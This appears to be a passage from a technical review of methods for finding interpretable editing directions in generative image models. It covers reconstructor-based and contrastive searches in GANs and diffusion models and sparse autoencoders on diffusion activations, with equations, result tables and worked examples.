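Voynov and Babenko also tried making the length-1 columns perpendicular to each other. They took the first K columns of the matrix exponential e^S, where Sᵀ = −S, which are perpendicular because (e^S)ᵀe^S = e^(−S)e^S = I. Both versions found similar directions. Perpendicular columns gave more varied results on anime faces and BigGAN, but columns constrained only in length can outnumber the dimensions of the latent space.

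### Accuracy and human ratings

Voynov and Babenko use two measures, reconstructor classification accuracy and mean opinion score. The first is the share of image pairs for which R guesses the direction correctly. To score random directions or coordinate axes, they keep A fixed and train only R. For the mean opinion score, eleven assessors looked at each direction applied to ten latent codes and judged whether it was consistent and easy to interpret. The score is the share of judgements that accepted the direction as both.

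| | MNIST | Anime faces | PGGAN faces | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, random directions | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Accuracy, coordinate axes | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Accuracy, learned directions | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Rating, random directions | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Rating, coordinate axes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| Rating, learned directions | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.69 |

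The learned directions are the easiest to tell apart on every dataset, as expected, because training optimises for this. Their interpretability ratings improve less consistently. On MNIST and anime faces, the search found many interpretable directions where there had been almost none. On PGGAN, accuracy in telling directions apart rose from 0.60 for random directions to 0.90, but the interpretability rating rose only from 0.29 to 0.30. On BigGAN, the learned directions were rated 0.69 and the coordinate axes 0.66, although the axes were harder to tell apart than random directions.

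The high rating of BigGAN's axes is surprising because the axes of a Gaussian latent space are usually no better than random directions. The likely reason is that this version of BigGAN splits the latent code into pieces and sends each piece to a different layer. The learned directions have the advantage of being more varied, which the rating doesn't measure. Of the interpretable axes, 83 percent changed colour or texture, while of the interpretable learned directions, 45 percent changed geometry, 35 percent texture and 20 percent colour.

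The number of directions has a large effect on the yield. For BigGAN, the results were:

| Number of directions K | 15 | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Interpretable directions | 5 | 9 | 23 | 68 | 83 |
| Accuracy | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

With only 15 directions, R can tell them apart even if each one changes several attributes, so training does little to separate the attributes. With a larger K, the directions are harder to tell apart, and each one tends to change fewer attributes. A larger K also produces duplicates, so the 83 interpretable directions do not represent 83 different attributes. On MNIST, the number of interpretable directions rose from 8 to 59 as K went from 16 to 128, but the interpretable share stayed close to half.

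Voynov and Babenko also tried to replace the assessors with an automatic measure. They trained a classifier to separate images shifted forward along a direction from images shifted backward, and used it to divide real photographs into two groups. They then trained a new classifier on those groups and tested it on the generated images. If the direction corresponds to something that varies in real photographs, the new classifier should do well. On PGGAN, the learned directions scored 0.66 and random ones 0.56, although people rated the two sets almost equally. On BigGAN, both sets scored 0.71, although people found 69 percent of the learned directions interpretable and only 19 percent of the random ones. The measure is therefore a poor substitute for human ratings. They used it to sort the directions before one person looked through them, which took about ten minutes for 128 directions.

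### Why distinguishable directions can be hard to interpret

Suppose one direction makes a face older and adds a smile, and another makes it older and removes a smile. An observer can easily tell them apart, but neither changes age or expression alone.

If the generator were linear, G(z) = Wz, and different codes always gave different images, the two images in a pair would differ by exactly εWaₖ. That difference identifies k for any set of directions, however mixed, as long as no two are parallel. A perfect observer would score 100 percent on all such sets, so the criterion couldn't favour clean directions over mixtures of them. This is similar to a more general theorem that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without further assumptions.

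In a real GAN, a direction's effect can vary from one code to another, and R is an imperfect network, so the criterion can favour some directions over others. A direction that always thickens the strokes of a digit is easier for R to learn than one whose effect depends on the digit. The criterion therefore rewards consistency, which is only part of what the assessors were asked to judge. For anime faces, R recognised random directions 85 percent of the time, but the assessors found none of them interpretable. Removing the strength term on MNIST left accuracy at 0.88 but lowered the rating from 0.47 to 0.27. Too much weight on strength also lowered the rating. At λ = 2, the rating was 0.25, and most directions had much the same effect, such as zooming.

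If the criterion depends on R's imperfections, the choice of R should matter. Schön, Selvan and Petersen (2022), in *Interpreting Latent Spaces of Generative Models for Medical Images using Unsupervised Methods*, found that it does. They applied the method to a GAN and a variational autoencoder trained on chest CT scans, with two reconstructors: LeNet, a small early image classifier, and the larger ResNet-18. ResNet-18 was more accurate in every configuration (0.95 against 0.93 with 100 directions in the GAN), but LeNet led to more directions that were easy to interpret. The same eight attributes, including body width, rotation and breast size, appeared in all configurations with varying degrees of entanglement, which suggests that they come from the generators and not from a particular reconstructor. One of the researchers, who had no formal training in reading medical images, labelled the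 directions, so the evidence is limited.

A direction can also be interpretable without being distinguishable from others. Most of the random BigGAN directions that assessors accepted were zooms. Each is a good control by itself, but a set of them is repetitive. This repetition lowers the accuracy without affecting the human rating.

### Curved paths

A fixed vector may have different effects in different parts of latent space. Tzelepis, Tzimiropoulos and Patras (2021), in *WarpedGANSpace*, replace each vector with a function f that assigns a height to every latent code, like a landscape, and move the code uphill:

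f(z) = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γᵢ‖z − sᵢ‖²)

Each term is a hill or a pit centred on a point sᵢ, with height αᵢ and a width that shrinks as γᵢ grows. The edit at z follows the gradient ∇f(z), scaled to length 1, so its direction changes as z moves. The reconstructor and the loss are the same as before, and training adjusts the centres, heights and widths.

The centres come in pairs, a hill and a pit of the same width. In the simplest case, the hill is at s and the pit is at −s, and the gradient is

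∇f(z) = −2αγ·exp(−γ‖z − s‖²)(z − s) + 2αγ·exp(−γ‖z + s‖²)(z + s)

If γ is very small, both exponentials are close to 1 and the terms in z cancel, leaving 4αγs. This vector is the same everywhere, so the path is straight. Straight directions are therefore a special case, and the search can still arrive at them if their effects are easier to tell apart.

The curved paths raised reconstructor accuracy from 0.90 to 0.99 on PGGAN, from 0.85 to 0.93 on BigGAN and from 0.88 to 0.98 on MNIST. Tzelepis and colleagues take this as a sign that the paths are more interpretable, but the ratings above show that accuracy is only weakly linked to interpretability. They used pretrained face classifiers to find the path most correlated with each attribute, and did not collect human ratings.

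For paths of equal length in PGGAN, the best curved path turned the head through 44 degrees, compared with 19 for the best of Voynov and Babenko's straight directions. The curved paths for smile and hair were also more specific. The curved path for skin colour was slightly less specific than the straight one and changed skin colour less. Even on the head-turning path, the strongest correlation was with a score for whether the face still looked like the same person. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because face recognition is less certain when a head turns.

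### Comparing the changes directly

Yüksel, Simsar and colleagues (2021), in *LatentCLR*, do without a reconstructor. They compare the changes that directions make in the generator's own activations. For a code zᵢ and a direction k, the change at a chosen layer is

fᵢₖ = (activations for the edited code) − (activations for zᵢ)

The same direction should cause similar changes in different images, and different directions should cause different changes. The loss for each edited code expresses this as

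−log [ Σ exp(sim(fᵢₖ, fⱼₖ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(fᵢₖ, fⱼₗ)/τ) ]

This is called a contrastive loss. Here sim is the cosine of the angle between two changes, and τ controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. The upper sum covers the other codes j with the same direction k, and the lower sum covers all codes j with every other direction l.

For example, suppose there are two codes and two directions, with τ = 0.5. If the changes that the first direction causes in the two images have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, the numerator is e^1.6, or 4.95. If the second direction's changes are perpendicular to the first's, the denominator is 2 and the loss is −0.91. If they instead have a cosine of 0.8 with the first's, the denominator is 9.9 and the loss rises to 0.69.

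The method runs the generator only up to the chosen layer, and searching BigGAN took about 20 minutes on two graphics cards. A direction can be a fixed vector, a matrix applied to z, or a small neural network that computes a new vector for each code. The network version found three kinds of smile in StyleGAN2. Directions learned on bulbuls, a kind of songbird, also worked on other BigGAN categories. For example, a direction that made the bird sit on a branch also made a bulldog sit or stand.

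Yüksel and colleagues asked 100 people about 32 of these directions and report that about 80 percent made a meaningful change, counting every answer except "no". On average, people answered "yes" for 14.4 of the 32 directions, or 45 percent, and "maybe" for another 10. On StyleGAN2 faces, LatentCLR performed about as well as GANSpace and SeFa. All three could add a smile, and GANSpace was slightly better than LatentCLR at removing one. Optimising for distinguishable effects gave no clear advantage over the much simpler variance-based calculations.

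### A reconstructor in h-space

Zhang and colleagues applied the reconstructor to diffusion models. They generate two images from the same random noise, shifting the h-space activations with Asyrp only for the second. A small network computes each shift from the current activations, and they multiply the shift by s to set its strength. The reconstructor takes both images and predicts the shift's direction and strength. Using an average shift over 20 images worked nearly as well, as in Kwon and colleagues' experiments.

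Fixing the length of the shifts doesn't work here, because the distribution of h-space is unknown. Zhang and colleagues first tried penalising pixel differences between the two images, with a weaker penalty for stronger shifts. The search still turned all digits into a few fixed, meaningless patterns. They then added a discriminator that learns to distinguish shifted images from unshifted ones, and trained the shifts to make that harder. This kept the images realistic. On celebrity faces, FID rose only from 15.8 to 16.7, and on dogs it fell slightly.

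Training is also more demanding than with a GAN, because the gradient has to pass back through 20 to 40 denoising steps. To save memory, Zhang and colleagues store only the noisy image from each step and recompute everything else one step at a time.

| | MNIST | Anime faces | Celebrity faces | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of directions | 32 | 128 | 256 | 256 |
| Accuracy | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
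| Rating | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The dataset with the highest accuracy has the lowest rating and the one with the lowest accuracy has the highest, which doesn't suggest that accuracy predicts interpretability, although four datasets with different numbers of directions are not a controlled comparison. The ratings are low partly because Zhang and colleagues deliberately searched for more directions than the number of attributes they expected, so many directions combine attributes, such as thickness and width. They did not test random directions, which would have ruined the images, so it is unclear how much the search improved on chance.

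### Learned vectors in place of a prompt

A text-to-image model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt. The difference between the predictions represents what the prompt adds to the image. Dalva and Yanardag (2023), in *NoiseCLR*, replace the prompt's embedding, the vectors that represent its text, with a learned vector dₖ. Its effect on a noisy image xₜ is

Δₖ = ε̂(xₜ, dₖ) − ε̂(xₜ, ∅)

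where ∅ is the empty prompt. They train the vectors with a contrastive loss like LatentCLR's, so that each dₖ has a similar effect on different images and an effect unlike those of the other vectors. To edit an image, they add a multiple of Δₖ to the predicted noise during some of the denoising steps. Edits from several vectors can simply be added together.

The search needs about 100 unlabelled photographs of one kind of subject, such as faces. Finding 100 directions in Stable Diffusion 1.5 took about 7 hours. As in GANs, the results depended on the number of directions. With 10, the directions controlled broad attributes such as age or a cartoon style, and the edits were slightly more entangled. With 50 or 100, some controlled lipstick, eyebrows or the chin. Searches on generated faces instead of photographs found far fewer directions, which Dalva and Yanardag attribute to flaws and biases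 in Stable Diffusion's images.

Each of the five directions tested with CLIP as a classifier increased its intended attribute, but the side effects were sometimes large. The "child" direction raised the score for "child" by 33 points and lowered the score for "Indian" by 38. In a study with 50 people, the edits scored 2.65 out of 5 for quality and 3.05 for disentanglement, which were the best scores of the five methods tested but only moderate.

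In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) criticise NoiseCLR's directions as potentially arbitrary and lacking a clear meaning. The contrastive loss does allow such directions, because it requires the vectors to have consistent and different effects, but not effects a person would recognise. However, their user studies did not include NoiseCLR, so they offer no direct evidence that its directions are worse than SliderSpace's.

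### Principal components of the outputs

SliderSpace chooses its directions by variance, but measures the variance in an outside network's description of the images. For a given prompt, Gandikota and colleagues

1. generate about 5,000 images from different starting noise;
2. take the predicted clean image at each denoising step and compute its CLIP embedding, a vector that summarises its content;
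3. find the principal components v₁, v₂, … of these embeddings;
4. train one small adapter for each component, so that switching it on moves the embedding along that component.

An adapter changes the generator's weights instead of its activations. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + αBA, where B and A are thin matrices and α is the strength. In the default version, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter has few numbers to learn. If Δφᵢ is the change in the embedding when adapter i is on, the loss is

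Σᵢ [1 − cos(Δφᵢ, vᵢ)]

The components are perpendicular, so if training succeeds, the adapters have clearly different effects as measured by CLIP. This method fixes the target changes in advance, whereas a reconstructor is trained together with its directions. Finding 64 directions took less than two hours on one graphics card. The method also works on FLUX.1-schnell, which has no h-space.

Most of the evidence for SliderSpace concerns image variety. Gandikota and colleagues switched on three random adapters for each image and asked people to compare the results with ordinary outputs of a fast version of the image generator SDXL. People judged the SliderSpace images more diverse in 72 percent of comparisons and more useful in 66 percent. For artistic styles, people judged them about as diverse as images made with the names of real artists, and more useful in 63 percent of comparisons. Ten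 adapters covered the range of styles as well as 64 manually specified ones did, and the benefit of adding more levelled off at about 40. These comparisons support SliderSpace as a way to explore what a model can make, but they don't test whether each adapter changes a single attribute, as Voynov and Babenko's assessors did. The labels in the examples came from the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

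### Supervision from pretrained networks

The later methods rely increasingly on networks that have already learned from human descriptions or labels.

| Method | What separates the directions | Outside knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN | A network trained with the generator | The number and type of attributes |
| Voynov and Babenko | A reconstructor trained during the search | None |
| WarpedGANSpace | A reconstructor trained during the search | Face classifiers, to select and score paths |
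| LatentCLR | Changes in the generator's activations | None |
| Zhang and colleagues | A reconstructor trained during the search | None |
| NoiseCLR | Changes in the predicted noise | Captions, through the text-to-image model, and a chosen set of photographs |
| SliderSpace | Changes in an image embedding | Captions, through CLIP and the text-to-image model, and a prompt |

NoiseCLR uses no prompts, but it feeds its vectors into the model where a prompt would normally go, and the model learned from captioned images how to respond to that input. Dalva and Yanardag acknowledge that their results depend on CLIP, which encodes the text in Stable Diffusion. CLIP also scores the edits, so the test shares some of the generator's biases.

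In SliderSpace, the outside network directly determines which differences count. CLIP learned from images and their captions, so it is likely to be better at representing differences that captions mention than those they leave out. Gandikota and colleagues warn that CLIP may miss culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. When they replaced CLIP with FaceNet, a face recognition network, the search found finer facial attributes. The method does not depend on captions, since DINO-v2, an image network trained without captions or labels, gave similar variety and agreement with the prompt.

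*ContraCLIP* (2022) keeps WarpedGANSpace's curved paths but defines them with language instead of requiring that their effects be distinguishable. Each path must follow the difference between CLIP's representations of two contrasting sentences. This gives every path a meaning from the start, but someone has to write the sentences, so the search can no longer find attributes that nobody thought to describe.

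## Sparse autoencoders on diffusion activations

The methods so far produce at most a few hundred directions, and most act on the whole image. This suits attributes such as age and head pose, which apply to every photograph of a face. A text-to-image model must also generate beaks, zips and knitted wool, which appear in few images and usually in only one part of each. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands of features for such content, each active in only some places on some images.

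### Parts and appearances in GANs

Researchers had already split GAN images into parts. The channel values at one position of a convolutional layer form a vector, which mainly affects one patch of the image. *Editing in Style* (Collins, Bala and colleagues, 2020) clustered these vectors by direction. In one 32 by 32 layer of StyleGAN, the clusters matched the eyes, nose and mouth of faces, or the beds, pillows and windows of bedrooms. Nobody had labelled these parts, but the researchers chose the layer and the number of clusters by looking at the results.

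To move parts between images, they measured which channels were strongest inside each cluster. To give one face the eyes of another, they copied the second face's channel scales (its StyleSpace coordinates) only for channels that acted mainly on the eyes. Eyes and mouths changed without much effect elsewhere, but a new nose also altered the rest of the face slightly. Edited faces had an FID of 5.4, compared with 4.4 for unedited ones. Pasting activations directly from one face to another also gave 5.4, despite visible misalignments, so FID is a weak test of local edits.

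A cluster puts each position in exactly one group, so it cannot record separately that a position shows hair and that the hair is brown. Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues (2022), in *PandA*, therefore separate parts from appearances. Let Z hold one image's activations at a layer, with a column for each position. They approximate it as

Z ≈ AΛPᵀ

Each column of P is a part, a map over the grid without negative values. Each column of A is an appearance, a vector over the channels. A and P are the same for all images, while Λ differs, and its entry λⱼₖ gives the amount of appearance j in part k. To find A and P, they minimise the squared error

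‖Z − A(AᵀZP)Pᵀ‖²

summed over many images. A low error requires the columns of P to be nearly perpendicular, and two maps without negative values can be perpendicular only if they don't overlap. The parts therefore settle in separate regions.

Adding an appearance vector at chosen positions changes only those positions, so a user can recolour a single eye. The factorisation found a "background" appearance in all five generators tested, and adding it over an object replaced the object with a plausible background. Producing the test images took 0.87 minutes including training, compared with 177 to 348 minutes for three earlier local editing methods. Because P is the same for every image, its parts should fit best when the photographs are aligned. The method allows at most as many appearances as the layer has channels.

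### More features than dimensions

That last limit matters if a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated it with a small network that compresses a list of feature strengths f into a shorter vector x and then tries to restore the list. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) gives the equations:

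x = Wf

f′ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b)

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and b is a learned constant. With five features and two dimensions, the network represented only the two most important features, each on its own axis, when the features were active most of the time. When each feature was zero 90 percent of the time, the network represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

The pentagon shows why superposition works only if interfering features are rarely active together. Its five directions have length 1. Neighbours are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31, while the other pairs have a dot product of −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with strength 1, then Wᵀx is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its neighbours and −0.81 for the rest. Adding a constant of −0.31 and applying ReLU removes everything except feature 1. But if features 1 and 3 are both active with strength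 1, Wᵀx is 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for feature 2, whose direction lies between theirs. The same constant and ReLU then remove both active features and leave feature 2, which is inactive.

A high-dimensional space can contain far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. *One-Step is Enough* (Surkov, Wendler and colleagues, 2024) cites a theorem that a space of d dimensions contains at least exp(dε²/8) directions whose dot products with each other are no larger than ε. For d = 1,280, the size of the activations studied in the paper, and ε = 0.3, this is about 1.8 million directions, whereas principal component analysis would find at most 1,280.

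### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo superposition by writing each activation h as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. An encoder computes a strength for every feature, and a decoder adds up the corresponding vectors:

s = σ(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_act)

h′ = W_dec s + b_pre

The columns f₁, f₂, … of W_dec are the decoder directions, the b terms are learned constants, and the function σ sets many strengths to zero. Training reduces the error ‖h − h′‖² while keeping s sparse.

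Sparsity is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can reconstruct the same activation in more than one way. For example, take three directions in two dimensions: f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.5, 0.87) and f₃ = (−0.5, 0.87). The activation (1, 1.74) equals both 2f₂ and 2f₁ + 2f₃, so both have zero reconstruction error. A preference for fewer active features selects 2f₂, which uses one feature instead of two.

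One way to express this preference is an L1 penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ. *CASL* (2026) uses the loss

‖h − h′‖² + λ‖s‖₁

In the example, the penalty is 2λ for the first solution and 4λ for the second. The penalty also makes active features weaker than they should be. With f₂ alone, the loss is (2 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at s = 2 − λ/2 rather than at s = 2.

TopK avoids this by keeping the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. Suppose the rows of W_enc are the same three directions and the constants are zero. For h = (1.2, 1.6), the encoder computes strengths of 1.20, 1.99 and 0.79. With k = 1, only f₂ stays active, and the reconstruction is (0.99, 1.72). The squared error is 0.06, compared with a squared length of 4 for h. In *TIDE*, Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) prefer TopK partly because it sets the number of active features directly,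 without a λ to tune.

The directions f₁ and f₂ are 60 degrees apart, like the two attributes that principal component analysis mixed into a sum and a difference. If two such attributes rarely occur together, most activations lie along one of two rays, and an SAE with k = 1 has the lowest error when its decoder directions follow those rays, which don't have to be perpendicular. If the attributes usually occur together, the SAE may use one feature for the combination.

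### Which activations to decompose

SAEs usually treat each location in the activation grid as a separate example and use the same dictionary everywhere. A feature's strengths over the grid form a heat map of where it is active, and adding its decoder direction at selected locations makes a local edit. Kwon and colleagues' edits in h-space instead shift the whole grid at once. *CASL* trains on each h-space location separately, so on an 8 by 8 grid a batch of 64 images gives 4,096 training vectors. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025) report in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning* that Ijishakin and colleagues had already trained SAEs on h-space in 2024.

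A single location's vector still contains information about the rest of the image, because attention layers mix information between locations. Surkov and colleagues could also predict a vector's place in the grid from the vector itself with 96 to 99 percent accuracy, although their model receives no explicit position signal. Some features can therefore depend on where something is as well as what it is.

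Researchers also choose between a block's output, which includes everything earlier blocks contributed, and its update, which is only what that block adds. Surkov and colleagues used updates to compare the roles of different blocks. Shabalin and colleagues used the full residual stream.

The remaining choice is which denoising steps to include. The simplest solution is a model that needs only one step.

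### Four blocks of SDXL Turbo

SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), makes an image in one to four steps. Eleven groups of transformer layers in its U-Net receive information from the prompt. Surkov and colleagues, who call these groups blocks, switched off each one in turn, looked at the effect on a few images, and kept the four with the most influence: down.2.1 in the first half of the U-Net, mid.0 in the middle, and up.0.0 and up.0.1 in the second half.

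The training data came from 1.5 million one-step generations with captions from a public dataset. Each generation gave a 16 by 16 grid of 1,280-dimensional vectors per block, for a total of 384 million vectors per block. Surkov and colleagues trained a separate TopK SAE for each of the four blocks, with 5,120 features in the main versions. They added a small loss term that trains permanently inactive ("dead") features to reconstruct activations too, and no features were dead at the end of training.

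With ten active features per location, the SAEs explained 59 to 74 percent of the variance in the updates. Replacing a block's update with the reconstruction changed the images somewhat. To keep this error out of their edits, Surkov and colleagues left the original update in place and added a multiple of the decoder direction:

ΔD′ᵢⱼ = ΔDᵢⱼ + Aᵢⱼf

Here ΔDᵢⱼ is the update at location (i, j), and Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the edit there.

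The table compares the blocks. To measure how specific a feature is, Surkov and colleagues computed the average CLIP similarity between ten images from the top 5 percent of those that activated it. They also subtracted each feature, scaled by ten times its original activation, and measured how much pixel values changed inside and outside the areas where it was active.

| Block | Apparent role | Variance explained | Similarity, SAE features | Similarity, neurons | Change in active areas | Change in inactive areas |
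|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | Composition | 74% | 0.76 | 0.65 | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | Unclear, more abstract | 59% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | Local details | 64% | 0.74 | 0.67 | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, texture and style | 67% | 0.73 | 0.66 | 125 | 27 |

Changing a feature in down.2.1 affected areas across the picture, while changing one in either of the two later blocks mostly affected the areas where it was active. This fits the blocks' apparent roles, as do two other measurements. Turning on up.0.1 features with an empty prompt produced images with higher CLIP texture scores than photographs of real textures. The image areas that activated a given up.0.1 feature also had more uniform colours than the areas that activated a given feature in the other blocks.

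For down.2.1, SAE features had a similarity score of 0.76, the first 50 principal components 0.66, all components together 0.58, and random images 0.57. This supports sparsity over variance, but the scoring method may favour sparse features. If a feature is active on only a few percent of images, the top 5 percent of those images are a narrow selection. A principal component has a positive value on about half of all images, so its top 5 percent would be a much broader group.

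GPT-4o labeled the down.2.1 features from example images, with labels such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles" and "Spectator Seating in Sporting Venues". The labels had a CLIP similarity of 0.21 to images that strongly activated the feature, compared with 0.12 to random images and 0.25 to images generated from the labels themselves. Turning on a feature with an empty prompt produced images that GPT-4o had not seen, and their similarity to the label was 0.19, so the features help cause the content their labels describe. But a feature does not always activate when that content is present. When Surkov and colleagues generated images from captions close to a feature's label, the feature was active somewhere in 60 percent of them, compared with 6 percent for the random baseline.

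### Transferring features between images

Surkov and colleagues built a benchmark, RIEBench, to test the features as editing controls. It contains 296 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little pig with big eyes" and the same prompt with a bunny. The pairs cover nine kinds of edit, including changes of object, pose, colour and style. The researchers generated both images from the same noise, used a segmentation network to outline the relevant regions, and removed pairs in which the images or outlines were wrong.

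To make the bunny more like the pig, they rank each feature by

γ = s_pig / Σ s_pig − s_bunny / Σ s_bunny

where s_pig is the feature's average strength inside the pig's outline, s_bunny is its average strength inside the bunny's, and the sums run over all features. A feature scores highly if it makes up a larger share of the pig's activation than of the bunny's. They then generate the bunny again, adding the highest-ranked features and subtracting the lowest-ranked ones.

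A good edit makes the image match the pig prompt better, as measured by CLIP, without changing the original more than necessary. For a given amount of change, SAE features gave a better match than individual neurons or whole activation differences in eight of the nine categories. The exception was object deletion, where the deleted object often reappeared elsewhere in the picture.

Adding the whole activation difference was still highly effective. As a user transfers more features, the SAE edit approaches this simpler one, apart from the reconstruction error. The SAE's main advantage is therefore that the user can transfer only part of a difference. The benchmark also uses prompts and outlines to select features, so it tests whether the features are useful, but not whether someone could find the right one without that help.

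The selected features partly confirm the blocks' roles. Edits to colour, material, background and style used features from up.0.1 most often, and the other edits relied mainly on up.0.0. Features from down.2.1 were rarely selected, which surprised Surkov and colleagues because these features had strong effects when turned on by hand. They may have been selected rarely because paired images start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, and so already share most of their composition.

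### From one step to many

SAEs trained only on SDXL Turbo's one-step generation still explained much of the variance when the model used four steps, and when they were applied to the standard SDXL model with 20 steps. After the beginning, the active features changed little from one step to the next. Features such as a tiger texture also worked in the standard model without further training.

The standard model requires one adjustment because it uses guidance, which combines the noise predicted with the prompt, c, and without it, u:

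ε̂ = u + w(c − u)

If a feature changes both predictions by δ, the result changes by only δ. If it changes c alone, the result changes by wδ, and if it changes c by δ and u by −δ, the result changes by (2w − 1)δ. With w = 7.5, these changes are δ, 7.5δ and 14δ. This assumes that a feature has the same effect on both predictions, but it fits what Surkov and colleagues saw. Adding the tiger feature to both had no visible effect, even at twice the strength, and adding it to one while subtracting it from the other worked best.

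For FLUX.1, which has a different architecture, they trained a new SAE with 12,288 features on the updates one transformer layer made during one-step generations by FLUX.1-schnell. The features also worked in four-step generations and in FLUX.1-dev, a slower version that they ran for 25 steps. To get high-quality results, they had to add each feature at every layer from the eighteenth onwards. The evidence for FLUX consists of example images.

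### Dead features and other dictionaries in FLUX

Shabalin and colleagues studied FLUX.1-schnell in more detail and had a problem with dead features that Surkov and colleagues had not had. When they trained SAEs on the residual stream without rescaling it, more than 99 percent of the features were dead, with or without an extra loss term for dead features. The SAEs could still explain more than 60 percent of the variance.

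A few dozen principal components contain most of the variance in the activations. Suppose one axis has a variance of 100 and ten others have a variance of 1 each. Reconstructing the first axis alone explains 91 percent of the total, so features for the other ten would add little. Shabalin and colleagues therefore rescaled the activations so that every principal component had the same variance, after which fewer than 30 percent of the features were dead. Standardising each channel worked about as well. High explained variance therefore does not guarantee a useful dictionary, which *D-Scope* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found in a comparison of 150 SAEs.

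The main comparison was between SAEs and inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA). ITDA builds its dictionary from real activations instead of learning it by gradient descent. If the dictionary reconstructs an activation badly, the method adds that activation as a new entry. Instead of an encoder, ITDA uses a search algorithm to find a few entries that add up to a given activation. Building the dictionary takes minutes, and each entry comes from a known place in a known image.

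At similar dictionary sizes, ITDA generally reconstructed the activations better than the SAEs. To compare interpretability, Shabalin and colleagues had the vision-language model Gemini 2.0 Flash describe what the highlighted areas of several images had in common, then judge whether the description fitted other images. SAEs and ITDA scored about the same. Individual neurons generally scored lower, though a few scored exceptionally high.

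On manual inspection, ITDA entries mostly responded to colours, textures and regions, while SAE features more often responded to objects such as hats and faces. This difference did not show up in the scores. A description such as "blue areas" can be accurate and score well even if the feature is of little use for editing. Shabalin and colleagues warn that the scoring may reward simple properties such as colour.

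SAE features could steer the images, but only when the prompt was already related to the feature. An anime feature changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Edits worked best when limited to the first five of seven steps, because steering at every step caused visible artefacts. Subtracting a feature removed only small details. Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have prepared a suitable image.

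### Conditioning the dictionary on the step

All these SAEs were trained on activations from a single denoising step, although activations change from step to step. One solution is to train a separate SAE for each step, but then it isn't clear which feature at one step corresponds to which at the next. Another is to train one SAE on activations from all steps, but then the same weights have to handle very different distributions.

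TIDE uses one dictionary and adjusts the activations to the current step. Before the encoder, it computes

x′ = x · (1 + scale) + shift

where the scale and shift depend on the step. Their starting values come from the diffusion transformer, which contains similar adjustments of its own. Huang and colleagues trained one such SAE for each of the 28 layers of PixArt-α, a text-to-image transformer, using 80,000 images with captions.

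Conditioning the SAE on the step reduced the mean squared error on new images from 0.0123 to 0.0102 and raised the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions from 0.935 to 0.944. Training on a random sixteenth of the locations in each image raised the similarity more, to 0.962 without conditioning and 0.964 with it. The plain SAE therefore performed almost as well as the conditioned one. Conditioning helped more in Mazur and colleagues' sparse networks for FLUX.1's text tokens.

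Huang and colleagues also replaced a layer's activations with the reconstructions and measured how well the transformer still predicted noise. Its loss was comparable to the original model's and lower than with other types of SAE. The reconstructions may be good partly because the sparsity limit is weak. The dictionaries in the comparison have 16 times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and the stated sparsity is 5 percent. If that means 5 percent of features are active at once, an activation with d dimensions uses 0.8d features. Surkov and colleagues used between 5 and 160 features for activations with 1,280 dimensions.

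The named features are also weaker evidence that interpretable features can be found without labels, because Huang and colleagues found the features for concepts such as "shadow" or "beak" by collecting 1,000 images of each concept and averaging the activations. They acknowledge that high-quality edits of complex scenes are still difficult to produce with SAEs.

### Features of the whole denoising process

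Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, instead give the SAE one location's activations from several steps at once. Each feature then has a separate vector for each step, so it describes a course of events. A simple version of this idea works badly, because anything that appears at one step usually remains at later ones. For example, content that appears at the third of six steps might have the strengths

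0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1

A feature for this content has to spend most of its length on repetition. Yeung and colleagues therefore predict each activation from the one before it and keep only the error of the prediction:

rᵢ = aᵢ − (Wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

They fit the matrix Wᵢ and the constant bᵢ by linear regression, separately for each location. If the prediction carries the content forward perfectly, the example becomes

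0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0

and the feature is tied to the moment when the content appeared. The SAE receives the first activation a₀ and the errors r₁ to r₅. To turn a feature back into ordinary activations, Yeung and colleagues start with its vector for the first step and repeatedly apply the prediction, adding the feature's own contribution at each step.

The experiment used activations from the middle block of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at six of its 50 denoising steps, across 50,000 generated images. The six activations together contain 7,680 numbers, and the dictionary has 3,840 features, of which 50 are active on average. Unlike most SAEs, this one has fewer features than input dimensions. It can still separate events in time, but it cannot learn more directions than the space has dimensions.

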